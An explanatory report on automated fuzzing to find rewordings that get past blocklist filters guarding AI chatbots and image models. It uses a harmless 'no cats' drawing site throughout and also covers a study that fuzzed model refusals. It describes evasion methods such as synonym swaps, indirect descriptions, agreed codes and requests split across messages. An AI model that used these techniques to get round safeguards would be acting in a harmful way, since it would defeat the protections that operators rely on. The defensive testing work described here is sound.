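# Automated fuzzing for phrasings that get past blocklist safety filters

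## Blocklist filters and fuzz testing

A blocklist filter is a program that blocks any text containing a word, phrase or pattern from a fixed list. Companies that run chatbots and image generators place these filters before and after their AI models to block unwanted requests and answers. People can word the same request in many ways, and a list covers only those that somebody thought of. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program generates many inputs, feeds them to the software being tested, and keeps those that reveal a failure. Fuzzing a blocklist means automatically generating rewordings of a forbidden request and recording which ones the filter lets through, so that the filter's owner finds the gaps before anyone else does.

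In this report, a phrasing is one wording of a request, and two phrasings are equivalent if they are requests for the same thing. A bypass is a phrasing that the filter lets through and that is still a request for the forbidden thing. A rewording that gets through because it is no longer a request for anything forbidden is an ordinary request and doesn't count as a bypass.

All the worked examples concern one imaginary website, where children type a request and an image model draws it. The owner has decided that the site will not draw cats. A cat that gets through harms nobody, so the examples can show real wordings.

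### How a blocklist decides

Let *L* be a set of patterns and *x* a piece of text. The filter follows one rule:

block(*x*) = 1 if at least one pattern in *L* matches *x*, and 0 otherwise.

A blocklist filter's behavior depends largely on what counts as a match. With exact matching, a filter that lists *cat* blocks any text containing it. The program can look for *cat* as a whole word or as three consecutive letters anywhere in the text. Searching for the letters catches *cats* but also *caterpillar*. A regular expression, a short formula describing a set of strings, gives finer control. In `\bcats?\b`, `\b` marks the edge of a word and `s?` means an optional *s*, so the expression matches *cat* and *cats* but not *caterpillar*.

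| Request | Whole word *cat* | Letters *cat* anywhere | `\bcats?\b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a cat | stop | stop | stop |
| Draw two cats | pass | stop | stop |
| Draw a caterpillar | pass | stop | pass |
| Draw a kitten | pass | pass | pass |

The owner can add *kitten*, of course, and then whatever turns up next.

One match is enough to block a text, regardless of context or other evidence, so all three versions block the acceptable request "Draw any animal except a cat". A text with no match passes, however obvious its meaning would be to a human reader. Adding a pattern never lets through a text that was already blocked, but it may well block some harmless text (overblocking).

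### Where the filter sits, and what else can stop a request

An owner can run the filter on the user's input, the model's output, or both. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for hosting AI models, customers attach separate lists to prompts and to completions, which are the model's answers. According to Microsoft's documentation, a match in the prompt returns an error. A match in the completion cuts the answer off, but the service still returns its usual success code, with a note that a list matched. On the drawing site, the output is a picture, so a word list can check only the input unless the owner adds a program that describes each drawing in words.

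A learned filter is a model trained to classify a text or an image as allowed or not. The drawing site's owner could collect a few thousand requests, label each one as asking for a cat or not, and train a classifier on them. The classifier might well stop "Draw a kitten" even if no one had put *kitten* on a list. However, nobody can tell by inspecting the classifier which requests it will stop. Microsoft's Content Safety service uses both kinds of filter. Its classifiers rate the severity of a text in categories such as hate and violence, and Microsoft describes blocklists as a way for customers to add their own terms.

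In a refusal, the request reaches the image model or chatbot, and the model itself declines with a reply such as "I can't draw cats here". This behaviour comes from the model's training or instructions and involves no separate filter.

A tester who asks for a kitten and doesn't get one therefore doesn't yet know why. The list may have matched, a learned filter may have flagged the request, or the model may have refused. A phrasing that passes the list may also fail at the next barrier, in which case it has bypassed the list but not the whole site. Testers have to state which component they were testing when they report any result from a fuzzing run.

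### Lists in current use

Blocklists are still used even though learned filters have become good. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a documentation page for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, describes word filters that look for exact matches in both prompts and responses. Customers can add up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and can also turn on a profanity list that Amazon maintains. Amazon suggests using the filters for offensive language and for the names of competitors or products.

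Microsoft's limits are similar. A Foundry list holds up to 10,000 terms, each either an exact string or a regular expression of up to 1,000 characters. Content Safety allows 10,000 terms across all of a customer's lists, with up to 128 characters per term. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made list of English profanity. It presents lists as a supplement to its standard classifiers, which it tells customers are sufficient for most moderation.

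China's standards give keyword lists a more central place. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, requires providers of public AI services to maintain a keyword library covering at least 17 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include incitement to subvert state power, obscenity and false information, and nine are forms of discrimination. The library should hold at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight and 100 for each of the nine, and providers should update it at least once a week. The minimums for individual risks total 2,500 (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so providers decide how to allocate the other 7,500.

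Under the committee's rules, providers "shall" cover the 17 risks in their keyword lists and "should" meet the keyword counts and update the lists weekly. A provider that misses a "should" can still pass the overall assessment. State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, builds on the committee's document and took effect on 1 November 2025. It repeats the figures (10,000 keywords, 200 or 100 per risk, weekly updates) in an appendix marked "for reference", but its main text makes the use of keywords mandatory. Providers shall check what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means", and a model that runs on the user's own device needs a module that reviews its output with technologies such as keyword libraries. The size of the list is therefore only a benchmark, though a provider preparing its paperwork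 for the regulator would probably treat it as a minimum. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

The Chinese benchmark recommends at least 10,000 entries, which is also the most that Amazon Bedrock's custom word filter can hold. A provider that relied on this filter alone to meet the benchmark would have no room for the weekly additions.

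The Chinese standards also treat the three barriers separately. The State Administration for Market Regulation defines a classification model as a machine learning model that sorts its input into categories, and it sets a separate test for refusals. Assessors draw at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse and at least 300 that it ought to answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second. A service with a very large keyword library could fail this test, because the library does not change how the model responds.

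These documents also use keywords to test a model's answers. TC260 asks providers to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and check the answers against keywords, and at least 90 percent of the answers must pass. If a provider uses the same list for filtering and testing, a bad answer that contains no listed words gets past the filter and also passes the test. The committee also requires a manual check on at least 1,000 questions and a separate check with a classification model. These should catch some of what the keywords miss.

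### Why owners keep using lists

Checking text against a blocklist takes little computation. A program can search a text for thousands of fixed strings in a single pass on ordinary hardware, which is presumably part of the reason the Chinese standard relies on keyword libraries for models on phones and other devices that may be offline. A list can also reduce use of the more computationally intensive filter behind it. Content Safety, for example, has a setting that ends the analysis as soon as a list matches, without running the classifiers.

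Lists are also predictable. Anyone who has the text and the list can work out the verdict in advance, and it stays the same unless somebody edits the list. When a parent asks why the site refused to draw a caterpillar, the owner can find the pattern responsible in a minute. Content Safety returns the matched term with the result. A learned filter returns a category and a severity, and it is much harder to explain why a particular sentence got its rating.

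The most practical advantage of blocklists may be that they are quick to update. Microsoft says a new term takes about five minutes to become active. If a bad phrasing starts to circulate, the person on duty can block that exact phrasing soon afterward, whereas retraining a classifier means collecting examples, training, and testing the result. AWS also lets customers set a filter to report matches without blocking anything, so they can see what a new pattern would catch before enforcing it.

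These advantages are real, and a blocklist is the right tool when its owner objects to a string rather than a meaning. If the drawing site's owner only dislikes seeing the word *cat* on the page, a pattern for *cat* and *cats* works almost perfectly. The same is true for a company that does not want its chatbot to print a competitor's name. But if the owner objects to pictures of cats, the words are only a proxy for the pictures, and any unlisted phrasing with the same meaning gets past the filter. Nearly all safety filters are of this second kind, so their owners need a way to find out how many phrasings the list misses, which they cannot learn by reading it.

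### Where fuzzing came from

Fuzz testing goes back to a graduate course on operating systems. A University of Wisconsin page on the method preserves the list of class projects that Barton Miller handed out in the autumn of 1988, with the fuzz assignment first. The idea came during a storm, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line and rain in the connection added stray characters to the typed commands. The noise was unsurprising, but the researcher did not expect it to crash standard programs.

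Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed up the accident with an experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which appeared in the *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990. They wrote a program named fuzz that produces streams of random characters, and a second program that passes these streams to interactive software, such as text editors, as if someone were typing. Scripts then ran one utility after another and looked for the memory dump that UNIX leaves after a crash. For non-interactive programs, the researchers used twelve kinds of stream, combining three lengths (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bytes) with the presence or absence of control characters and of the null character.

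They tested 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX, but tried only one program on one of the versions. On the other six, between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung. An IBM version that had gone through commercial product testing did best, with 12 failures out of 49, and the worst version had 25 out of 75. The programs that failed included vi and emacs, the most popular editors of the day. Many of the causes were mundane. Some programs, for example, wrote past the end of an array because their programmers had never expected such a long line.

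Random typing worked so well partly because failures were easy to recognise. In testing, an oracle is the check that decides whether a test revealed a failure. Miller and colleagues counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung, and as succeeding otherwise, even if its output was nonsense. This oracle is crude, but it takes almost no effort to apply and works on any program. The researchers did not claim that their tests were exhaustive, and wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a given program.

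A random string of five characters crashed csh, a command interpreter, by making it print a number that did not exist, in a field eight characters wide. The researchers changed the width by hand to 888,888,888 characters, and the new string made most copies of csh hang while they printed spaces. In today's terms, they used a successful input as a seed (a starting input from which to make variants) and mutated it.

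In 1995, Miller repeated the study with a new group (Miller, Koski and colleagues, *Fuzz Revisited*). Every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, but failure rates were still significant five years after the first study published its list of bugs and fixes.

Purely random input is unlikely to pass several specific checks in a row. For example, a program might check the first four bytes of a file one after another and crash only if all four have particular values. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file triggers the crash with probability 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that can detect how far each file got can try values for the first byte until the program moves on to the second check, then keep that file and work on the second byte, and so on. If it tries the values in order, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

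American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), released in November 2013, made this kind of feedback standard practice. AFL inserts code into the program under test to record which jumps each run makes between parts of the program. Its documentation, *The afl-fuzz approach*, describes the procedure. The fuzzer loads the user's starting files into a queue, takes the next file, and trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged. It then mutates the file repeatedly, adds any variant that causes a new jump to the queue for further mutation, and moves on to the next file. AFL can do this without understanding the file format because it only has to detect when a variant causes a new jump.

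*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzz testing as running a program on inputs its developers may not have expected, to see whether it violates a security policy. The policy can be any rule whose violation shows up when the program runs, such as "The program must not crash" or "No request for a cat gets past the filter." A blocklist is a very convenient target for a fuzzer because it takes plain text, responds in a fraction of a second, gives the same answer every time, and fails on the inputs its author did not expect. The generator has to produce readable phrasings, since random characters almost never form a request. The oracle, which determines whether a test has found a violation, changes more. In Miller's study, the operating system produced a memory dump when a program crashed, so the violation was detected automatically. With a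 filter, the fuzzer can automatically detect whether the text got through, but a person or another program still has to decide whether "Draw a small striped hunter of mice" is a request for a cat.

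## How a fuzzer searches for phrasings

A fuzzer for a blocklist starts from a few requests that the filter ought to block, changes them, sends the results to the filter, and repeats. Manès and colleagues describe fuzzers of all kinds with one such loop. The program picks a starting point, generates a test from it, runs the test, checks the outcome, and updates its pool of starting points. For the drawing site, the loop could look like this:

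```
pool = the seeds
bypasses = empty
while queries remain:
    parent = choose a phrasing from the pool
    child = mutate(parent)
    verdict = filter(child)
    if verdict is "pass" and child still asks for a cat:
        add child to bypasses
    if child is worth mutating again:
        add child to pool
```

Suppose the list contains only the pattern `\bcats?\b`, and the pool holds two seeds, "Draw a cat on a sofa" and "Draw two cats". In the first round, the fuzzer picks "Draw a cat on a sofa" and applies a rule that replaces one word with a similar word. The rule happens to replace *sofa*, so the child is "Draw a cat on a couch". The filter finds *cat* and blocks the request. The child didn't get past the filter, but it is a readable request for a cat, so the fuzzer adds it to the pool.

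In the second round, the fuzzer picks this new phrasing and applies the same rule, this time replacing *cat* with *kitten*. The result, "Draw a kitten on a couch", matches no pattern, so the filter lets it through. A kitten is a cat, so the fuzzer records a bypass, along with the two steps that produced it. The owner can then undo the steps one at a time to find the gap in the list. The filter still lets the prompt through when *couch* is changed back to *sofa*, so the gap must be *kitten*.

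An owner who runs the list on their own computer gets the verdict directly. On a live service, the fuzzer has to infer it from the reply, which is easy to get wrong. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) sent 300 paraphrased requests to each of five test systems and counted a request as blocked if the reply contained a fixed refusal message or had the HTTP status 403 (forbidden) or 429 (too many requests). A fuzzer aimed at a list should instead respond to a 429 by waiting and sending the phrasing again, because that status usually means only that requests are arriving too fast. Counting it as a block made sense in the study because the study also covered rate limits. A fuzzer that reads only status codes would wrongly record a pass whenever Foundry cuts off an answer with its usual success code.

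### Kinds of mutation

Most mutations fall into five kinds. Spelling mutations alter a word's characters but leave it readable. Word-choice mutations replace, add or remove words. Structural mutations change the grammar, for example by turning a command into a question or the first person into the third. Framing mutations change only the text around the request. In the fifth kind, a language model rewrites the whole sentence, which may make several of these changes at once.

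Some of these changes can't get past some patterns. "Could you draw me a cat?" gets past a pattern for the phrase *draw a cat*, but no change of grammar gets past a pattern for the word *cat* while that word remains. Framing doesn't help against a list that already matches the request, because adding text around a match doesn't remove it. Framing can still affect whether a learned filter blocks the request or a model refuses it, so an owner should include it when testing the whole site but can leave it out when testing only the list.

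Testers can invent mutation rules or collect them from real users. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) collects them from users to test software that moderates online messages. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from English and Chinese datasets. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, and thought that the writers of 121 of these had deliberately altered the text to get past moderation. The researchers derived eleven rules from what they saw: six that change characters, four that change words, and one that surrounds a message with harmless sentences. Such rules reflect what people really do, but they cover only tricks that users had already found by the time of the study.

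A fuzzer also needs to decide which word to change. "Draw a cat on a sofa" has six words, so a random choice picks *cat* one time in six. Wang and colleagues targeted words that are common in toxic messages and rare in ordinary text. The owner of a blocklist can do better because they can look up which word matched.

Fuzzers often apply several mutations in a row, and small changes of meaning add up. *Cat* becomes *kitten*, then *pet*, then *hamster*. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the final prompt is for an animal that the site allows. The fuzzer should therefore compare every child with the original seed, not just with its parent.

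### Blind and guided search

A blind fuzzer picks seeds and mutations at random, while a guided fuzzer uses the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. AFL, for example, keeps a file if it makes the program take a jump it hasn't taken before.

Arcuri and Galeotti (2021), in *Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs*, explain guidance with a program that takes a certain branch only if a number *x* equals 42. If the fuzzer can measure the distance |*x* − 42|, it can rank 50 as closer than 100,000 and keep reducing the distance until it reaches zero. If it can only check whether *x* equals 42, it can't rank one wrong number above another. Programmers call such a yes-or-no value a flag. According to *FlagRemover* (2011), a guided search degenerates into random testing when it has only flags to guide it.

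A blocklist returns only a flag showing whether a prompt is blocked. "Draw a cat" and "Draw the small furry pet that purrs, my cat" are both blocked, although deleting "my cat" from the second would make it a bypass. The flag therefore doesn't help the fuzzer choose the more promising phrasing.

But even sparse guidance can help. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) compared a guided search with a random walk on 23 web services. Each method ran 30 times per service, for 1,000 steps each time. The guided search scored each test by how close it came to reaching particular branches of the code. Its tests ran 47.4 percent of the lines on average, against 31.2 percent for the random walk, even though the random walk sent more calls. The scores were mostly flat, and on average the longest stretch without any change took up 82 percent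 of a random walk.

Some filters reveal more than whether they flagged a request. *Blacklight* (2020), a paper on defending neural networks, distinguishes attacks that see a score from attacks that see only the final decision, and reports that the number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how much the target reveals. Learned filters often produce a score, and a blocklist can produce a crude one if its owner counts the matches. A request that contains both *cat* and *kitten* might match two patterns, and a mutation that removes one of them makes progress by lowering the count. Most short requests contain only one match, however, so the count drops straight from one to zero, with no intermediate value to guide the search.

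A fuzzer can also be guided by information from inside the filter. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small language models that classify movie reviews, news stories and software issues. Their guided methods estimated how much each word contributed to the model's output and mutated the most influential words first. This produced 2.3 times as many verified failures as mutation by simple rules. With a blocklist, the influential word is the one that matched, so the list's owner gets most of the benefit of guidance without having to estimate each word's influence.

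A fuzzer doesn't need much guidance when bypasses are common. If each test independently has a probability *p* of being a bypass, the first bypass takes 1/*p* tests on average. With *p* = 0.25, that is four tests, and a method that doubled *p* would save two. With *p* = 0.0005, it is 2,000 tests, and doubling *p* would save 1,000. Filters in use are often closer to the first case. For example, some of Wang and colleagues' mutation rules got past commercial moderation software more than half the time.

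Guidance also takes time. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much longer a systematic method can spend on each test before random testing becomes faster overall. They divided a program's possible inputs into classes that behave alike. A random tester may test the same class repeatedly, while their idealized systematic tester never does. Random testing is faster, on average, at covering the classes that contain a share *x* of all inputs if the systematic method takes more than 1/(*ex* − *ex*²) times as long per test, where *e* ≈ 2.718. For *x* = 0.9, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than about 41 milliseconds to keep up.

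A call to a large language model can take a hundred times as long as swapping one word for another. Böhme and Paul's comparison doesn't fit this case exactly, because they assume that both methods draw on the same inputs, while a language model also finds phrasings that no word swap would produce. They suggest starting with random testing and switching to the slower method once it would find more per unit of time. This still applies to a blocklist, where it means running the fast mutation rules first and bringing in the language model when new bypasses become rare.

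### Checking that the phrasing still asks for a cat

Getting text past a blocklist is easy, since nearly all text passes. The hard part is getting past it with a request for a cat. The oracle therefore has two parts:

bypass(*x*) = 1 if block(*x*) = 0 and *x* asks for a cat, and 0 otherwise.

A fuzzer that doesn't check whether a mutated prompt still makes the original request will count harmless prompts as successes. If "cat" is blocked, a spelling mutation may turn "Draw a cat on a sofa" into "Draw a cot on a sofa". The filter correctly lets this through, but the fuzzer reports a gap in the blocklist. Miller's original program, which produced random characters, would score close to 100 percent on such a test without ever requesting a cat. Guidance makes the problem worse, because a fuzzer that keeps whatever passes will fill its pool with prompts that no longer request a cat and then mutate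 those.

This used to be a serious problem in tests of language software generally. In *AEON* (2022), human evaluators judged 44 percent of 500 automatically generated test sentences to be false alarms. The average score for keeping the original meaning was 2.6, where anything below 3 counted as inconsistent. Language models and the programs that check their output have improved a great deal since then, but a more recent study shows that the second check is still necessary.

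In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, behave as their developers claim in published safety documents. They were testing the models' refusals rather than a blocklist, but they faced the same question about meaning. They ran a blind fuzzer five times, for 20 minutes each, on 97 seeds from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model ought to refuse. Of the fuzzer's seven mutation operators, three replaced, inserted or deleted words, two switched between the first and third person, one paraphrased the sentence with a small language model, and one replaced the social group mentioned in the request with another.

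Each variant had to pass up to four automatic checks before it could enter the pool:

- **Grammar.** A model trained on human judgments of grammaticality had to give it a score of at least 0.5.
- **Naturalness.** Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, could be at most twice that of the seed.
- **Meaning.** A program turned the seed and the variant into vectors, and their cosine similarity had to be at least 0.80. The researchers skipped this check when the operator swapped one social group for another, since that changes the vectors on purpose.
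- **Difference.** The variant could not be more than 95 percent similar, character by character, to its parent or its seed. This kept near-copies out of the pool.

A stricter final selection left 1,836 variants. The researchers read a sample of 150 and found that 134 (89.3 percent) still had the seed's harmful intent.

They then sent all the variants to both models. Three automatic judges labeled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority decided the label. In 312 cases, a model had refused the seed but apparently complied with the variant. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19. Only 88 of the 312 variants (28.2 percent) clearly kept the seed's intent, 159 had lost it, and the rest were unclear or the researchers disagreed about them. The judges also made many mistakes. Of the 135 responses to variants whose intent was intact or unclear, the researchers considered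 94 not to be compliance.

Although 89 percent of the variants kept their meaning, only 28 percent of those that led to apparent failures did, because a model is far more likely to answer a request that has become harmless. The study has 3,417 responses to variants of seeds that the model had refused. If the sample of 150 is typical, roughly 365 of these variants had lost the harmful intent and 3,050 had kept it. At least 159 of the 365 led to an apparent failure, which is over 40 percent, compared with 88 of the 3,050, or about 3 percent. Most of the apparent failures therefore came from the small share of variants that had lost the harmful intent.

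With a blocklist too, the variants that lose the original meaning are the ones most likely to pass, so testers have to check the apparent bypasses, not just a sample of everything the fuzzer generated. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate 1,100 generated messages, and the average toxicity was high, at 4.51 out of 5. But they drew the messages from all their variants rather than from those that got past the filters, so their bypass rates may be somewhat too high. Moshood and colleagues may have undercounted failures because they read only the cases that the automatic judges had flagged. Any real failure that the judges labeled a refusal is missing from their count of 19.

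Reading everything is expensive, and most testers will want a program to do some of it. Vector similarity is a weak test of meaning for this purpose, since "Draw a cat" and "Draw a dog" are similar sentences. Chen and Besenk used a model that estimates the probability that one sentence entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true as well. They ran it in both directions and took the lower value:

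*M*(*x*, *x*′) = min(P(*x* entails *x*′), P(*x*′ entails *x*)).

A one-way entailment test could accept "Draw an animal" as a rewording of "Draw a cat", because anyone who draws a cat draws an animal. The two-way test rejects it because drawing an animal doesn't entail drawing a cat. But the two-way test is stricter than a blocklist needs. It also rejects "Draw a sleeping kitten", which asks for more than "Draw a cat" does, even though the site's owner wants to know if that phrasing gets through. For a blocklist, the new phrasing only needs to entail a request for a cat.

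Entailment models make mistakes too. In one of Chen and Besenk's own examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scored 0.65 out of 1, though most readers would say the reviewer's opinion had changed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for what such mistakes do to a result. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then on average

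measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose 1,000 variants get past the cat filter and 20 of them really ask for a cat. A judge with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 5 percent accepts 18 of the 20, plus 49 of the other 980. The fuzzer reports 67 bypasses, and nearly three quarters of them are false. When real bypasses are rare, even a small FPR can produce more false bypasses than real ones. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between filters. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. Because it errs in different directions, the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent.

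### Measuring the result

Once the tester has a set of confirmed bypasses, there are several ways to turn them into a number. Let *N* be the number of variants that the fuzzer sent, leaving out the seeds themselves, and *B* the number of confirmed bypasses among them. The simplest measure is the bypass rate over all tests:

*R*(all) = *B* / *N*.

Some seeds may get past the filter before anyone mutates them. Their variants say little about whether rewording helps, so many researchers drop them. Let *N*′ be the number of variants whose seed the filter did block, and *B*′ the number of bypasses among these:

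*R*(blocked seeds) = *B*′ / *N*′.

The third measure is the effort that a bypass takes. If there are *m* seeds, and the first bypass for seed *i* comes at query *q*ᵢ, the mean number of queries to the first bypass is

*Q* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₘ) / *m*.

These can disagree even about a simple change to the list. Suppose the drawing site's old list has a pattern for *cat* and *cats*, and the owner adds one for *kitten* and *kittens*. A tester makes ten variants of each of four seeds, all of them real requests for a cat, and sends the same 40 variants in the same order to both versions. The numbers are invented:

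| Seed | Bypasses, old list | Bypasses, new list | First bypass, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a cat | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | query 3 |
| Draw two cats | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | query 5 |
| Paint my cat asleep | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | query 7 |
| Draw a kitten | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | query 1 |

| Measure | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| *R*(all) | 15/40 = 37.5% | 10/40 = 25% |
| *R*(blocked seeds) | 6/30 = 20% | 10/40 = 25% |
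| *Q* | 4 | 4 |

The new list scores better on the first measure, worse on the second and the same on the third. It blocks everything the old list blocked and more, so it can't be worse at blocking requests for cats. *R*(blocked seeds) rose because the old list let "Draw a kitten" through, which excluded that seed and its nine bypasses from the calculation. The new list blocks the seed, so the seed's five remaining bypasses now count. *Q* stayed the same because the added pattern caught only variants that came after the first one that worked.

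*R*(blocked seeds) is a sensible measure of how often rewording gets a request past a filter that would otherwise stop it. It is a poor way to compare two filters unless the tester uses only seeds that both of them block. Wang and colleagues used this measure in tests where Baidu's moderation software flagged 985 abusive messages and Huawei's flagged 598, out of 1,515 each. Each company's rate therefore describes a different set of messages, and Huawei's filter, which missed more of the originals, had more of them excluded from its score.

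Another common figure is the share of seeds for which at least one variant works. In the cat data this is 100 percent for both lists, and reporting it would be just as accurate as reporting 25 percent. The figure also depends on how many times the tester tries. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an attempt that succeeds with probability *p* succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. One published comparison that they criticize drew 392 responses per request for one of its methods, enough for even a *p* of 0.01 to give 98 percent. Moshood and colleagues report their refusals both per response and per combination of model and seed. Their 19 confirmed failures are about 0.6 percent of the 3,417 responses but affect 11 of the 167 combinations, or 6.6 percent.

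*Q* has its own weakness when a seed yields no bypass before the queries run out. Suppose "Paint my cat asleep" had produced none in its ten variants. The tester would know only that its *q* is more than 10. Dropping the seed would lower *Q* from 4 to 3, making the filter look easier to get past even though it had blocked more variants. Anyone who reports *Q* should therefore also give the query limit and the number of seeds that reached it without a bypass.

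## Why no list can cover every phrasing

The number of ways to word a request grows very quickly with its length. "Please draw a small cat happily sleeping on an old sofa" has eight places where another word would do: *please*, *draw*, *small*, *cat*, *happily*, *sleeping*, *old* and *sofa*. With six interchangeable options at each place, the number of forms is

6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 6⁸ = 1,679,616.

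A ninth place would raise the count to just over ten million. The count is rough because it includes some combinations that sound odd and ignores changes of word order. The real totals for longer sentences are far higher.

The best measurements come from machine translation research. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) wanted to score translation programs against every correct translation of a sentence instead of the usual handful. They took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and had annotators build a network of English equivalents for each. An annotator typed alternatives for a short phrase, such as *prime minister*, *premier* and *head of government*, saved them as a unit, and used that unit inside longer phrases until the network covered the whole sentence. Each path through the network is one translation. Each sentence took an annotator two to two and a half hours.

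The annotators worked from different starting points, which made a large difference to the median number of translations per sentence:

| Starting point | Arabic sentences | Chinese sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign sentence | 770,000 | 100,000 |
| One good English translation | 140 million | 170 million |
| The same, plus three other translations | 590 million | 7.8 billion |
| All annotators' networks together | 21 billion | 26 billion |

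The first three rows are for a single annotator. The totals are large because the options for each word multiply, so 24 words with an average of 2.7 options each already give about 22 billion combinations.

Some paths are not good English. Dreyer and Marcu showed 1,836 of them to three English speakers, and at least one of the speakers accepted 90 percent as grammatical. These were the paths closest to translations that people or programs had produced, so the rest may well be worse. But even if only one path in a thousand were usable, the typical Arabic sentence would still have 21 million translations.

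The gaps in the networks are a bigger obstacle to a complete list than the number of sentences, since a computer could store 21 billion of them in a few terabytes. When Dreyer and Marcu compared the networks with independently written translations, the closest path still differed by 19 percent of its length on average for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese. About half of the differences were trivial, such as an optional *the* or a *this* in place of *that*. *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation* (Apidianaki, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2018) showed that programs can also build the networks, but the results were only middling on large, noisy data.

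### One entry can stop a million sentences

A strong objection to this argument is that a blocklist doesn't need to contain whole sentences. The single entry *cat* stops every sentence containing that word. In the example with eight places, each option for *cat* appears in 279,936 of the forms, so one entry for each of the six options stops all 1,679,616. The drawing site's owner needs a list of words for cats, and English probably has a few dozen in common use, well within the 10,000 entries that Amazon and Microsoft allow.

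The objection is right about sentences that contain a word for a cat. To see where it fails, it helps to state exactly what the list has to do. Let *E* be the set of texts that ask for a cat and *H* the set of harmless texts. A perfect list *L* meets two conditions:

- for every *x* in *E*, at least one pattern in *L* matches *x*;
- for every *y* in *H*, no pattern in *L* matches *y*.

It's easy to block every forbidden phrasing with a pattern that matches everything, or to let all harmless text through with an empty list. Doing both is a covering problem in which the list's owner has to find, for every forbidden phrasing, some part that doesn't also occur in harmless text.

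Strictly, even the entry *cat* fails the second condition, because it blocks "Draw any animal except a cat". Most owners would accept that much overblocking. Phrasings made up entirely of ordinary words are harder to block, because every short part also occurs in many harmless requests. The only safe entry for such a phrasing is a part long enough to be specific to it, perhaps the whole sentence. That entry blocks only one phrasing and its near copies, so the owner is back to listing sentences and faces the millions of combinations that the objection was supposed to remove.

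### Phrasings with no word to list

"Draw the animal that drinks milk from a saucer and always lands on its feet" clearly describes a cat without using the word. The filter's owner could add *lands on its feet* to the list, but this would also block a request for a frog that lands on its feet. A regular expression could require both *milk* and *feet*, but it would block "Draw a calf drinking milk, still wobbly on its feet". Each refinement makes the pattern less likely to block harmless requests but easier to avoid with another description.

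Image models do respond to descriptions like this. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would draw 50 well-known film, cartoon and game characters when the prompt didn't name them. The main model in the study, Playground v2.5, drew about 60 percent of the characters recognizably when given their names, and about 48 percent when given descriptions of about 60 words that never mentioned the names. A vision model judged the pictures and was right 82.5 percent of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but leaving out the name clearly made only a small difference.

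He and colleagues also tried keywords alone, ranked by how often they occurred alongside the character's name in a large collection of image captions. Twenty keywords worked better than the 60-word description, and for some characters two were enough. These were generic words an owner could hardly ban. The researchers warn that indirect requests could get past safeguards that look for names. In their examples, a commercial image service refused to draw two characters when asked by name but drew both from descriptions.

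Adding translations to a blocklist can stop harmless prompts, because a word that is forbidden in one language may be harmless in another. An owner who wants to block cats can add *gato* and *Katze* from a dictionary, but adding the French word, *chat*, would also block "Draw two friends having a chat". Listing *un chat* instead would miss *mon chat*, *le chat* and *petit chat*. The more languages the model understands, the more often catching every forbidden phrasing conflicts with allowing harmless prompts.

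Codes cause a more basic problem. Suppose a child tells the site that *button* will mean a cat, describing the cat without using any listed words. The child then writes "Draw a button asleep on a sofa", which is now a request for a cat, though another child could send the same sentence to ask for an actual button. The sentence belongs to both *E* and *H*, depending on what came before it, so no list that checks one message at a time can treat both children correctly, however many entries it has.

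A request can also be split across several messages without any code. A child might ask for a rabbit, then for shorter, pointed ears, then for a long tail and a different nose. Each message is harmless and could be part of an honest attempt to draw some other animal. Checking the whole conversation would catch a listed phrase split between two messages, but this conversation contains no listed phrase.

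### Vocabulary that keeps growing

New words also create gaps. An owner who wrote a thorough list of cat words in 2000 couldn't have included *lolcat*, because that word for a captioned picture of a cat spread a few years later. The pattern `\bcats?\b` doesn't match it.

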